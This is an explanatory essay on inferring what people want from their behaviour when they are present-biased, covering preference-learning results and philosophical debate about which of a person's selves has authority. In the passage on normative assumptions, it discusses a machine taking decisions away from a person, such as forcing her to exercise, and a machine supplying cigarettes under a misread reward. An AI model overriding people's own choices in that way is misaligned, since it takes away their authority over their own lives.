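Shah and colleagues were cautious about these results because a neural network plans inexactly. For a rational person, an exact planning algorithm reached 98 per cent, while the learned planners reached about 87. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the bias. That seems right for people who make no random errors, because their final destination usually reveals the best reward. But it is too pessimistic for time-inconsistent people who also make random errors, for whom learning the planner gained more than 20 percentage points over assuming noisy rationality.

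But that gain appeared only when the network had first seen people act on known rewards. Without those examples, it did about as well as the noisy-rational assumption. Using this method on real people would require many examples where we already know what a time-inconsistent person wanted, and we would have to assume that the person has the same biases in every task.

### Recent methods

These studies of time inconsistency are early by machine learning standards, and their algorithms all learned from simulated behaviour. Skalse and Abate have since defined the planners more rigorously, with noisy versions of resolute, naive and sophisticated planning for any discount function. When a sophisticated agent has several possible plans, their definition lets it choose at random between actions it values equally.

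Other recent methods address different departures from rationality. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers how limited a person's memory is from behaviour that would otherwise look irrational. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own α, because someone demonstrating a task to a robot may attend to some features and neglect others. The robot then asks for demonstrations that focus on the neglected features. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) models people who rate language models' answers, and lets α vary with the answers they are comparing. None of these methods estimates present bias, and adjusting α does not correct for it. With a lower α, the smoker's cigarettes are weaker evidence that he likes smoking, but they still count towards that wrong conclusion.

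*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption, made by Evans and colleagues and most other researchers who model human error, that a person's way of choosing stays fixed during the observations. Alice may learn from her first lapse and take Beth's route the next time, and an algorithm that assumed a fixed type would have to explain both trips with one setting.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that observing a person's choices, however long one does it, is not enough to separate some biases from her preferences. It shows this for confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. An experimenter can separate this bias from her preferences by adding a series of trials in which nothing she does earns a reward.

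## Why behaviour alone cannot settle what an agent wants

An algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour needs either an assumption about how people plan or examples of people whose rewards are already known. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without either.

In the easiest case for the observer, she already knows what a person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise, so watching him for longer would teach her nothing. This complete record is his policy, which results from applying his planner p to his reward function R. The observer knows the result, p(R), and has to work out p and R from it.

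Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. An agent's policy depends on both its reward function and its planner, which is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. Inferring both from the policy is like finding two numbers when you know only that their product is 12. For any reward function, some planner yields the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce that policy regardless.

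Acting cautiously doesn't guarantee the machine low regret either. Its regret is the gap between the best result it could have achieved and the result it did achieve, both judged by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. Since observing the person excludes no reward function, the machine can't rule out that this one is the person's true reward function.

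Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is. The comparison is a little loose, because what someone wants may be a fact about his mind even if his behaviour doesn't reveal it. But the practical difficulty is the same, since the observer needs an assumption that she can't get from her observations.

### Five accounts of a smoker

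The present-biased smoker's daily cigarette is worth 1 to him when he lights it but −4 without discounting. Armstrong and Mindermann's method produces four other accounts of his behaviour. Three are what they call degenerate, because they reproduce his policy without explaining it, and the fourth reverses the sign of everything in the original account.

| Account | His reward function | How he chooses | How a machine would serve it |
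|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 6 for a cigarette, −10 a day later | Highest discounted value | Help him quit |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed routine | Do anything at all |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | Highest immediate reward | Help him carry on |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | Lowest immediate reward | Stop him doing anything he usually does, breakfast included |
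| Negated | −6 for a cigarette, 10 a day later | Lowest discounted value | Give him more cigarettes |

In the negated account, a cigarette is worth −6 + 10/2 = −1 to the smoker, and he lights it because he always picks the worst option. This account predicts exactly the same behaviour as the other four. But without discounting, the cigarette is worth −6 + 10 = 4, so a machine relying on this account would keep supplying him with cigarettes.

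The greedy account also comes up in practical algorithms. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that if a person is noisily rational, the logarithm of her probability of taking each action is itself a reward function that explains her behaviour. For a man who smokes on 73 per cent of days, the logarithms are −0.31 for smoking and −1.31 for abstaining. At α = 1, that gap of 1 unit produces exactly his behaviour, but we learn nothing new about him from these rewards.

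*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses a similar problem, which is that a reward function that gives every action the same number fits any behaviour. Its algorithm favours the reward function under which the observed people do best compared with a baseline behaviour that the researcher knows, or assumes, to be much worse. What we infer about the smoker would therefore depend on the baseline. He would seem to care about his health if the baseline were a man who smokes twice as much, but to like cigarettes if it were a man who has quit.

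### Why simplicity doesn't rule out the bad accounts

Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation that fits their data, and one might hope this would eliminate the degenerate accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Applying a planner to a reward function takes one instruction, and if the pair fits the data, the result is the policy. So no account that fits can be much shorter than the policy. The three degenerate accounts are at most a line or two longer than the policy, which puts them among the shortest that fit. In the greedy account, for example, the extra lines give a reward of 1 to the action in the policy and 0 to the rest, then pick the action with the highest reward. The negated account is about as long as the present-biased one, since they differ by two minus signs.

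Armstrong and Mindermann also need to show that the reasonable account is longer, which they argue but do not prove. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of these people has to include the size of the effect for each product, and to class it as a bias while classing willingness to pay more for better chocolate as an ordinary preference. They infer that such an account contains a lot of information that the policy lacks. They add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

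These arguments show that the reasonable account is complex, but the claim requires it to be more complex than the policy. Human behaviour is also very complex, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by first calculating what the person wants. In that case the degenerate accounts, which are built from the policy, would contain the reasonable one and be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann don't rule this out, and present their claim as a conjecture.

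The length of a program also depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable account has the code "0" and every other account takes up pages. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic steps, such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign, take little code, though how little is a matter of intuition. Ordinary programming languages easily meet this condition, but nobody has established which language is right for measuring simplicity.

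Neither objection rules out the negated account. Even if the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour did calculate what he wants, a few more symbols would reverse those wants, and which version was shorter would depend on the programming language. Simplicity might eliminate some silly accounts, but it would be reckless to use it to decide whether he wants to be healthy or ill.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting the program's running time doesn't penalise the indifferent account, since following a routine takes no longer than running the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate accounts but admit mixtures of them, such as one in which a man is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

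Simplicity works well in physics, although this argument may seem to apply there too. A physicist could describe the universe as an empty beginning plus a law that lists everything that ever happens. But physicists mainly want predictions, and when two theories predict different things, an experiment can decide between them. The five accounts of the smoker make all the same predictions and differ only on what would be good for him.

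### When the observer already knows the bias

The degenerate accounts depend on assuming a strange planner, so knowing the planner in advance might help. Chan and colleagues found that an algorithm can learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one if it knows exactly how she is irrational. But Skalse and Abate prove that even if the observer knows an agent's discount function and knows that the agent is naive, the agent's behaviour may not reveal what it would choose without the bias.

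The gym example can illustrate the problem if we compare its original reward function, A, with another, B. Under B, the agent likes having a membership, slightly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from being fit. Going home is worth 0 under both.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying to the naive agent | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 |
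| Value of exercising to the naive agent, after buying | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total: buy and exercise | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total: buy and go home | −1 | 1 |

A naive agent with k = 1 gives each available action the same value under A as under B, so in both cases it buys the membership and goes home, and it makes random errors equally often. But an adviser who gives the future full weight would tell the agent with A to exercise and the agent with B to buy the membership and go home.

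Three changes turn A into B. The first removes the benefit of 30, and the second makes exercise 15 units less unpleasant. Together they leave the agent's decision about whether to exercise unchanged, because the benefit is one step away at that point and counts for 15. The third change makes the purchase 2 units better. At the start, the agent valued its plan to exercise at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. After the first two changes it plans to go home, which is worth 0, so the extra 2 units restore the value of buying.

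Skalse and Abate call this kind of change naive potential shaping. Let Q(s, a) be what action a is worth to a naive agent in situation s. Two reward functions differ by naive potential shaping if

Q_B(s, a) = Q_A(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Φ(s), the potential, is a number that depends on the situation but not on the action. In the gym example, Φ is 30 after the agent has exercised and 0 before. The agent's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between its options, so subtracting the same number from all of them changes nothing.

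Skalse and Abate also prove the converse, that if two reward functions lead to the same noisy naive behaviour, they must differ by naive potential shaping. Even unlimited behavioural data can therefore only narrow the candidates to one family of reward functions related by this shaping. They prove a parallel result for sophisticated agents. A sophisticated agent with reward A, which goes home at once, behaves exactly like one that gets −1 from buying, −1 from exercising and 0 from the benefit.

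*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the choices of exponential discounters are ambiguous in much the same way. The ambiguity does less harm in their case, because every reward function in the family leads to the same recommendations if the adviser uses the agent's own discount factor in the same environment. The recommendations can differ when the adviser uses a different discount function, which anyone who regards present bias as an error has to do.

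Skalse and Abate show that this problem is almost universal. In any environment where the agent has some influence over where it ends up next, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the agent but different behaviour in an exponential discounter. The only exception is when the discounter gives the next step exactly the same weight as the agent does.

Skalse and Abate's proof raises one reward and lowers the next. Suppose the proof adds 10 to the reward for reaching some situation and subtracts 20 from the reward for whatever the agent does next. An agent that gives the next step half weight is indifferent to this change, because 10 now is worth 20 a step later. An agent that gives the next step full weight loses 10. A large enough change of this kind reverses the second agent's decision without affecting the first agent's. Earlier selves would weigh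 the two rewards differently, so Skalse and Abate make the change at the first situation that the agent can do anything to reach or avoid.

The proofs cover environments that end within a fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which reward functions are compatible with a resolute agent's behaviour, though the loan argument also applies to resolute agents. A more important limitation is that the rival reward function only has to exist and may not be believable. Most people would find A a better description of a gym-goer than B, in which fitness is worth nothing. But they would be relying on what they know about people in general, since this agent's choices fit both.

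### Taste or error

An agent that doesn't discount and has reward B also values buying at 1, exercising at −1 and going home at 0. So the observer can't distinguish a gym-goer with reward A and a present-biased planner from one with reward B and a perfectly rational planner. The first wants to be fit but fails to act on it, while the second enjoys owning a membership, would rather not exercise, and does what she wants.

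The question is therefore whether her present bias is part of what she wants or an error in how she pursues it. Part of this question is factual, because bets could test whether she predicts her own behaviour correctly. The naive gym-goer, who has reward A, buys because she expects to exercise, so she would bet that she will go, and lose. The rational gym-goer, who has reward B, would bet that she won't. If a woman keeps losing such bets, her forecasts are wrong by any standard.

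But a sophisticated agent makes no such mistake and still counts the next step at half, so there is no false belief to correct. Calling its impatience an error requires a standard for how much the future should count, and the agent's choices don't supply one. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a standard a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what a person wants or what counts as rational that observation can't establish.

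The assumption matters a great deal once a machine acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine serving the reward function of someone it models as irrational can often do better by taking decisions away from her. If the gym-goer has reward A, forcing her to exercise after she bought the membership would raise her undiscounted total from −1 to 13. If she has reward B, forcing her would lower it from 1 to 0. These totals don't account for the coercion itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their framework doesn't yet capture a person's interest in deciding for herself.

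### What more evidence can add

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching an agent in a wider range of situations can reveal what it wants, provided the agent is rational. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who sees a rational agent act in enough environments can recover its reward function, apart from changes of scale that don't affect its choices.

Suppose someone offers the gym-goer a pill that makes her fit without exercise. The pill is worth 30 to her under A and nothing under B, so if she pays a lot for it, B is wrong. But a rational agent with a third reward function, C, would also buy the membership, go home and pay for the pill. C gives 1 for buying the membership, −31 for exercising and 30 for the benefit. Offering her a binding appointment to exercise in a week would test C. A present-biased agent with reward A would accept, since a session a week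 away is worth about 1.33 to it, while a rational agent with reward C would refuse, since the session is worth −1 to it.

If she accepts, C is wrong too. But she might still be rational if an exercise session she has booked is a different outcome for her from one she chooses on the day. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, for example, a booking would spare her the effort of resisting temptation. The choices of Strack and Taubinsky's snackers don't rule out time consistency either, because the snackers learn something between their two choices. Each new test eliminates some reward functions, but the tests can't show that the gym-goer is biased unless the observer limits which differences between situations may matter to her.

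The observer must also know what options the agent had. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of algorithms that learn from people's travel, warns that someone who seems to prefer staying at home may have children to look after, no transport she can use or nowhere to go. Varying her situation would reveal such a constraint, but only if the observer thought to vary the relevant part of it.

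People can also say what they want. The smoker may tell his friends that he wishes he could quit. But Armstrong and Mindermann's framework treats speech as one more kind of action, so the greedy account can explain the remark by adding a reward for making it. We find this absurd as a description of a person because we assume that people usually mean what they say about their own wants. If we grant that assumption, their statements give us a great deal of evidence about what they want.

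But even sincere people contradict themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's stated values varied with the order of the questions, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A time-inconsistent person's answers also depend on when she is asked. The gym-goer with reward A would sincerely say at the start that she wants to exercise, and at the gym door that she doesn't.

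Regret is also hard to interpret. An impatient but time-consistent person who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may wish tomorrow that she had waited, even though she never broke a plan. We can infer from her regret what her later self would have preferred, but we need a further assumption to conclude that her earlier self made a mistake.

The same action can serve different desires, so an observer who could also see how a person reasoned would learn more about what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman playing poker against Bob who has a strong hand and calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she worked out her chances from the cards, she expected to win and wants the money, but if she worked them out from Bob's confident manner, she expected to lose and wants to please him.

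To use evidence about an agent's internal calculations, an observer has to know what each part of the calculation stands for, which is hard in a computer program and much harder in a brain. This evidence also wouldn't settle whether present bias is a mistake. A perfect brain scan might show that a smoker represents 10 units of harm and then halves them because they are a day away, without showing whether the smoker is wrong to halve them.

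People nevertheless judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, and they hope that a machine given a few of these could infer the rest from data. In some fields, even assuming that people choose well seems good enough. Few drivers, for example, face anything like the smoker's conflict when they choose a road. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

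Shared judgement would also rule out the degenerate accounts, since hardly anyone would say that the smoker wants nothing or wants to be ill. It gives less guidance on whether his impatience is an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Evans and colleagues asked people about the three trips to the donut shops and the café, they also split almost evenly over what the agent preferred. Where people do agree, it may be because they are all onlookers. An onlooker feels no craving, so he sees the cigarette much as the smoker sees one he could have next week, and he may side with the smoker's plan to quit for that reason alone.

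## Whether the planning self or the acting self has authority

Suppose a man can spend Friday evening drinking with friends. The evening would give him 10 units of pleasure, and Saturday's hangover would take away 14. His present bias is β = 0.6, he doesn't discount the future in any other way (δ = 1), and he knows in advance how both days would feel.

On Thursday he multiplies both the pleasure and the hangover by 0.6, so the evening is worth 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4, and he plans to stay at home. On Friday the pleasure is immediate and he discounts only the hangover. The evening is now worth 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6, so he goes out. Without present bias, it would be worth −4 on either day.

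He changes his mind only because the hangover's harm to him is between 10 and 10/0.6, or about 16.7. Below that range, Thursday's planning self and Friday's acting self would both want to go out, and above it, both would want to stay at home. Within it, a friend wondering whether to call him on Friday has to side with one self or the other. Rasmusen (2008), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, finds a range of this kind in a model of smoking.

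### The long-run criterion

Many economists give authority to the planning self. When O'Donoghue and Rabin compared people who put off a report or used up a cinema coupon too soon, they judged each person's welfare by her utilities with β set to 1, a rule economists now call the long-run criterion. They imagined a period before the first choice, in which the person has nothing to decide and gives all later periods equal weight. They considered this viewpoint natural because economists use present bias to describe self-control problems, in which people pursue immediate pleasure in ways they disapprove of in the long run.

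By this criterion, going out leaves the man worse off by 4. On Thursday he also thinks he should stay at home, but he puts the loss at only 2.4. Suppose he could make sure of staying in by spending 3 units of effort on Thursday. He would refuse, since 3 is more than 2.4, although by the long-run criterion the effort is worth making. Applying the criterion can therefore mean overruling the planner as well as the acting self.

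The long-run criterion also differs from deferring to whichever self comes first. Suppose the man could go out on Thursday too, with the same pleasure and the same hangover a day later. On Thursday he would prefer to go out that night and stay at home on Friday. Deferring to his first self therefore gives him one night out, on Thursday or Friday depending on which day we start from. By the long-run criterion, going out is a mistake on either night. Rasmusen distinguishes these two versions of the rule, and describes the long-run self as one that exists before all the others and gets nothing from present sensations. Caliendo and Findley (2014) point out in *Commitment and Welfare* that the two versions recommend almost the same plan in models of saving with many periods and typical values of β. The recommendations differ more when there are only a few periods, as there are here.

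Caliendo and Findley quote several critics who call both versions arbitrary. The economist Ariel Rubinstein reported the complaint in 2006, though he didn't share it, by asking why the first self's utility should be the basis for judging welfare. Isabelle Brocas, Juan Carrillo and Mathias Dewatripont wrote in 2004 that the practice has no normative foundation. Gul and Pesendorfer objected that it leaves a policymaker "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". Their objection applies to both versions, because Thursday's self no longer exists on Friday and the long-run self never existed.

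Gul and Pesendorfer object for a more general reason. They hold that when economists say a policy makes someone better off, they should mean only that the person would choose it. On that view, whether the drinker's choice on Friday is good for him is not a separate question from whether he makes it. But on Thursday he would also choose to lock himself in. Gul and Pesendorfer's own model avoids this conflict by giving him one fixed ranking of menus, which works only if he minds being tempted. If he doesn't, equating welfare with choice gives one answer on Thursday and another on Friday.

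Rasmusen thinks it isn't unreasonable to set aside an excessive concern with the present, but notes that we don't ordinarily call people's tastes illegitimate. For example, nobody overrules a man's choices because he likes opera too much. Anyone who defends the planning self's authority therefore has to explain why a strong concern with the present should be treated differently from other tastes.

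### Agreement at a distance

One answer is that Thursday isn't special, because the man takes the same view on other days. On every earlier day, he also values going out on Friday at −2.4. Even on Friday, he values going out the following Friday at −2.4. If he had to go out on both Fridays or neither, going out would be worth 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8 to him, and he would stay at home. So the acting self rejects a general policy of giving acting selves what they want.

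The number of selves on each side proves little about which self has authority. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, consider letting a majority of a person's selves decide, but object that the selves need not count equally. The size of the majority also depends on whether we count one self per day or one per hour. The distant selves agree only because none of them is facing a drink, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

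For the same reason, it doesn't help to ask the man which of his choices should count. Economists sometimes ask people to choose between deciding now and deciding later, and take their answer to show which decision is better. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, point out that people have to make this choice before they make either decision. The planner therefore makes it, and we can trust the result only if we already assume that the planner is unbiased.

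The acting self's own refusal to go out on both Fridays is better evidence, because that self has the drink in front of it. But the refusal shows only that he would give up tonight's drink if he had to do so to stay at home next week. If his two decisions are independent, he can go out tonight and still stay at home next week.

### Regret

Saturday's self also agrees with the planner, against the self that drinks on Friday. Suppose Saturday's self gives Friday's pleasure a weight w, from 0 if past pleasure doesn't count to 1 if it counts in full. The evening is then worth 10w − 14, which is between −14 and −4. This is negative whatever the weight, so on Saturday he wishes he had stayed at home.

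Caliendo and Findley develop this argument for people who save over a lifetime and discount hyperbolically. At every age, such a person wants to save less from then on than she first planned. But if she could also change her past choices, she would have saved more than she first planned. At fifty, for example, she cares more about being fifty than about having been twenty, so she wishes she had spent less at twenty.

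They then simulated how much each self would gain if the person had kept to her first plan, as a share of the gap between what she actually does and what that self would consider ideal for her whole life. The plan closes between 23 and 100 per cent of the gap, depending on her age, if she discounts the past in the same way as the future, and between 6 and 100 per cent if she ignores the past. Because every self gains whatever weight the past gets, they conclude that deferring to the first plan isn't arbitrary, at least for saving.

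The result doesn't apply to the drinker, because on Friday he loses 1.6 by staying at home. The saver's regret isn't impartial either. She regrets what she spent at twenty because she puts extra weight on the age she has now reached, which is the same partiality to the present that the long-run criterion rules out.

People can also regret choices that were worth making. If Friday's evening were worth 30 instead of 10, the man would gain 16 by the long-run criterion. But if he ignores past pleasures, he will still regret it on Saturday, when only the hangover is left. Philosophers call this attitude future bias, a preference for having pleasures in the future and pains in the past. Latham, Miller and Norton write in *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias* that philosophers often assume future bias is rationally permissible but near bias, the preference for having pleasures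 sooner and pains later, is not. Someone who trusts Saturday's regret and dismisses Friday's craving may be relying on that assumption, which they would then have to defend.

People also regret restraint. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention the adage that few people on their deathbeds wish they had spent more hours at the office. Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who acknowledges that something people do on impulse may be one of the best experiences of their lives, even if they would have chosen otherwise beforehand and regret it afterwards.

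### Endorsement and planning

Another defence of the planner rests on what a person thinks of his own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to be moved by that want. He described one addict who hates his craving and wishes it had no power over him, and another who is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Both take the drug, but only the first acts on a desire he rejects.

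On this account, the drinker should follow his plan if he wants the plan, not the craving, to govern him. He might want this even on Friday with a glass in his hand, so the account doesn't favour one date over another. But he might instead be glad to be someone who drops his plans when his friends call, and the numbers 10, 14 and 0.6 fit either case equally well.

Gary Watson asked in *Free Agency* (1975) why a desire about desires should have special authority, when it is only one more desire. Such a desire can also change with time. If a man wants on Thursday to be abstemious and on Friday to be sociable, his desires about his desires conflict too. Frankfurt later answered that a person can be wholehearted, meaning no longer divided about which desire to side with. This seems right for people who have reached that state, but it doesn't help someone who is still torn.

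Michael Bratman bases the planner's authority on what plans are for. People can't constantly reconsider everything, so they settle some matters in advance to coordinate with others and with themselves over time. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he argues that someone who lives by plans should care how he will see his decision when the plan is over. If he would then be glad to have kept to it, and would regret having dropped it, he has a reason to keep to it even though he would now rather not. The drinker's plan passes this test, because on Saturday he would be glad to have stayed at home and would regret having gone out.

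Some plans fail Bratman's test. In a puzzle devised by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a fortune if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money before the time comes to drink, so you would later regret having drunk the toxin. A resolute agent that had managed to form the plan would drink it anyway. Under Bratman's test, the agent has no reason to drink it, which makes his position more plausible than a general demand to carry out plans.

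But it also makes his position depend on regret. A miser who plans never to take a holiday may be glad at the end of every year that he didn't, and would have regretted the expense if he had. His plan passes the test of regret, although many people would think his judgment was better when he was tempted to go.

### When the planner is cold, too strict or ignorant

Schelling collected cases in which it is harder to side with the planner. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1983), he recalled a film of *Moby-Dick* in which sailors hold down Captain Ahab while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg with a hot iron to close the wound. Ahab begs them to stop. Most viewers side with the sailors because the treatment saves his life. Schelling asked how anyone could know whether an hour of extreme pain is more than a life is worth, and said he didn't know. The people who approve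 of the treatment, including Ahab after he recovers, aren't in pain when they judge it.

Another of his cases is a woman who, before giving birth, asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic even if she begs for it. The psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked women about anaesthetic before, during and after labour. They tended to want to avoid it beforehand, shifted towards wanting it during active labour, and shifted back afterwards. As with the drinker, the earlier and later selves agree against the one in the middle, yet it is far from obvious that the doctor should refuse a woman who asks for anaesthetic during labour.

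Daniel Read, who ran the snack experiment with van Leeuwen, warned in *Which Side Are You On?* (2006) against siding automatically with the far-sighted self. A calm planner may have little idea of what she will feel later. In the snack experiment, people's appetite when they ordered affected what they chose for a week later, and a woman who has never been in labour may misjudge its pain much more than they misjudged their future appetite. If she changes her mind because she has found out how much it hurts, that change doesn't make her time-inconsistent.

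The drinker could be ignorant in the same way. Suppose the evening would really be worth 15 to him, but on Thursday he can only imagine it being worth 10. Going out would gain him 15 − 14 = 1 by the long-run criterion, so the planner is wrong by the criterion that was supposed to support it.

A planner can also understand a desire well and still be too strict with it. Someone who diets to the point of illness may plan every meal in advance and count an ordinary lunch as a lapse. She makes the plan calmly, keeps to it for months, and regrets the lunch afterwards. If the lunch is still good for her, the planner's authority can't come from calmness, consistency or later regret alone.

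### The case for the acting self

Under the opposite policy, which Mitrouchev and Buonomo call the present rule, each self decides when its time comes. This fits the traditional principle of consumer sovereignty. They find the rule as arbitrary as deferring to the first self, but an argument in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes it seem less arbitrary.

Parfit compared two theories of what a person has most reason to do: whatever would make his life as a whole go best (the self-interest theory), or whatever would best achieve the aims he has now (the present-aim theory). A defender of the self-interest theory argues that Saturday's hangover gives the man a reason to stay at home on Friday, even if he hardly cares about it yet, but thinks that a stranger's headache gives him no such reason because it isn't his. Parfit replied that if a reason can depend on whose pain it is,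 it might equally depend on when the pain occurs. The defender should therefore explain why he treats the two differently.

Even if Parfit is right, the present-aim theory gives the acting self less authority than it seems to. Under the theory, the man has most reason on Friday to go out, but on Thursday he had most reason to hide his wallet so that he couldn't. Each self should try to get its way. The theory gives a friend no guidance about which self to help, because it concerns what the man has reason to do and leaves open what is good for him. Parfit also preferred a version in which some aims can be irrational in themselves, and excessive concern with the present might be one of them.

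Parfit's second argument relies on the psychological links between a person at different times, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. These links weaken over the years, and Parfit thought it may be rational to care less about a future self when the links to it are weaker. His example is a boy who takes up smoking although he knows he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later.

The argument may excuse the boy, but it gives little support to the drinker, who will have nearly the same memories, intentions and character on Saturday as on Friday. Weak links can't justify discounting the hangover by 40 per cent overnight. With β = 0.6 and δ = 1, he discounts an illness fifty years away by the same 40 per cent, even though the links weaken gradually over that time. If they weaken steadily, they would support something closer to exponential discounting.

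Parfit also argued that we should regard great imprudence as morally wrong, which counts against the acting self. If the boy's future self is like another person, then giving that self a disease is like giving one to another person. The weaker the links between the boy and his future self, the less he can say that the harm concerns only him.

A further question is whether Thursday's wish still counts on Friday. Many philosophers think that people benefit when their desires are satisfied. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) points out that a person often desires something at one time and gets it only when he no longer wants it. If the drinker stays home on Friday, he satisfies a desire he had on Thursday but has since lost. If a desire counts only while he has it, the planner's wish carries no weight. If past desires also count, we need a reason to respect Thursday's wish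 but ignore what he wanted to be when he was six.

### Temporal neutrality

Philosophers who side against the acting self usually appeal to temporal neutrality, the view that when a pleasure or pain occurs does not in itself affect how much it matters. Henry Sidgwick, quoted in *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?*, held that nobody should choose a lesser good now over a greater one later, unless the later one is less certain. John Rawls took the same position in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

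In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to explain why dates don't matter. Someone who knows he will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning now, even if he doesn't feel like it. Nagel argued that a person who sees himself as persisting through time sees every part of his life as equally real, so a reason that will apply later already has force. On this view, the drinker treats Saturday as if it were less real than Friday. The drinker could answer that strangers are as real as he is and he still cares less about their headaches. Nagel accepted the comparison and argued that other people's interests give us reasons too, but many people who believe in prudence would not go that far.

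Neutrality is a stricter standard than the long-run criterion, which removes β but leaves δ alone. If the man also had δ = 0.7, the evening would be worth 10 − 0.7 × 14 = 0.2 by the long-run criterion, so going out would be right. Under neutrality it would still be a loss of 4, because a hangover is just as bad when it comes later. The planner is not neutral either. On Thursday the man gives the neutral answer about Friday only because both the evening and the hangover are still in the future. He would happily go out on Thursday itself.

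Podgorski (2025) remarks in *Rationality and Time Bias* that common sense approves of some ways of caring about time and not others, but that these attitudes are surprisingly hard to justify. One possible justification is that time biases make people's lives go worse. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* reviews studies in which people who discount the future steeply are more likely to smoke, save less and die earlier. These studies mostly measure impatience, which a time-consistent person can also have.

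The paper then reports a direct test on 930 people in the United States. Participants imagined an employer who would serve their favourite lunch, or the one they disliked most, on one day of a three-year contract. They said whether they would rather have it tomorrow or in three months, and filled in five questionnaires about their happiness and outlook on life. The researchers found no link between near bias and any of the scores. They also found no link for present bias in their statistical test, although their discussion refers to one.

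This is weak evidence that time biases are harmless. The lunch was equally good on either date, so people gave up nothing by wanting it sooner, whereas the drinker accepts 14 units of misery for 10 of pleasure. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, although they would expect many of the near-biased people to also make trades that leave them worse off. They also cite a 2020 study in which people who discounted less were more satisfied with their lives. But people answer questionnaires from the perspective of the present, so a believer in neutrality could reply that someone who discounts the future will also overrate how well his life is going.

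### Whether personal identity decides the matter

Mitrouchev and Buonomo argue that economists should ask what makes someone the same person over time before they give any self authority. It would be unclear whose welfare economists were judging if the man on Thursday and the man on Friday were different people. If they are the same person, economists should base the kind of rule they use on the relation that makes them so. Mitrouchev and Buonomo compare four candidates for that relation.

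| What makes him the same person | A difficulty | Rules it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological links, such as memories and desires | His preferences are part of his psychology, and they conflict | Rules based on coherent preferences |
| A continuous living body | If surgeons moved his brain to another body, he would seem to go with it | No clear implication |
| A story in which he makes sense of his life | Someone must already persist in order to tell it | Rules based on how he understands his choices |
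| Social relations, such as norms and roles | Welfare might come to depend on conformity | Rules based on norms and institutions |

Mitrouchev and Buonomo illustrate the differences between the four theories with John, who first prefers an academic career and later prefers to drop it and travel the world. On the psychological view, one might say he made a mistake when he left, because his stable preference was for the career. On the narrative view, the career may have been better for him at first and travelling better later. On the social view, which choice is better may depend on whether his own values should prevail over what people expect of him. Mitrouchev and Buonomo don't say which choice is best for John, and they find that philosophers don't agree on any of the four theories.

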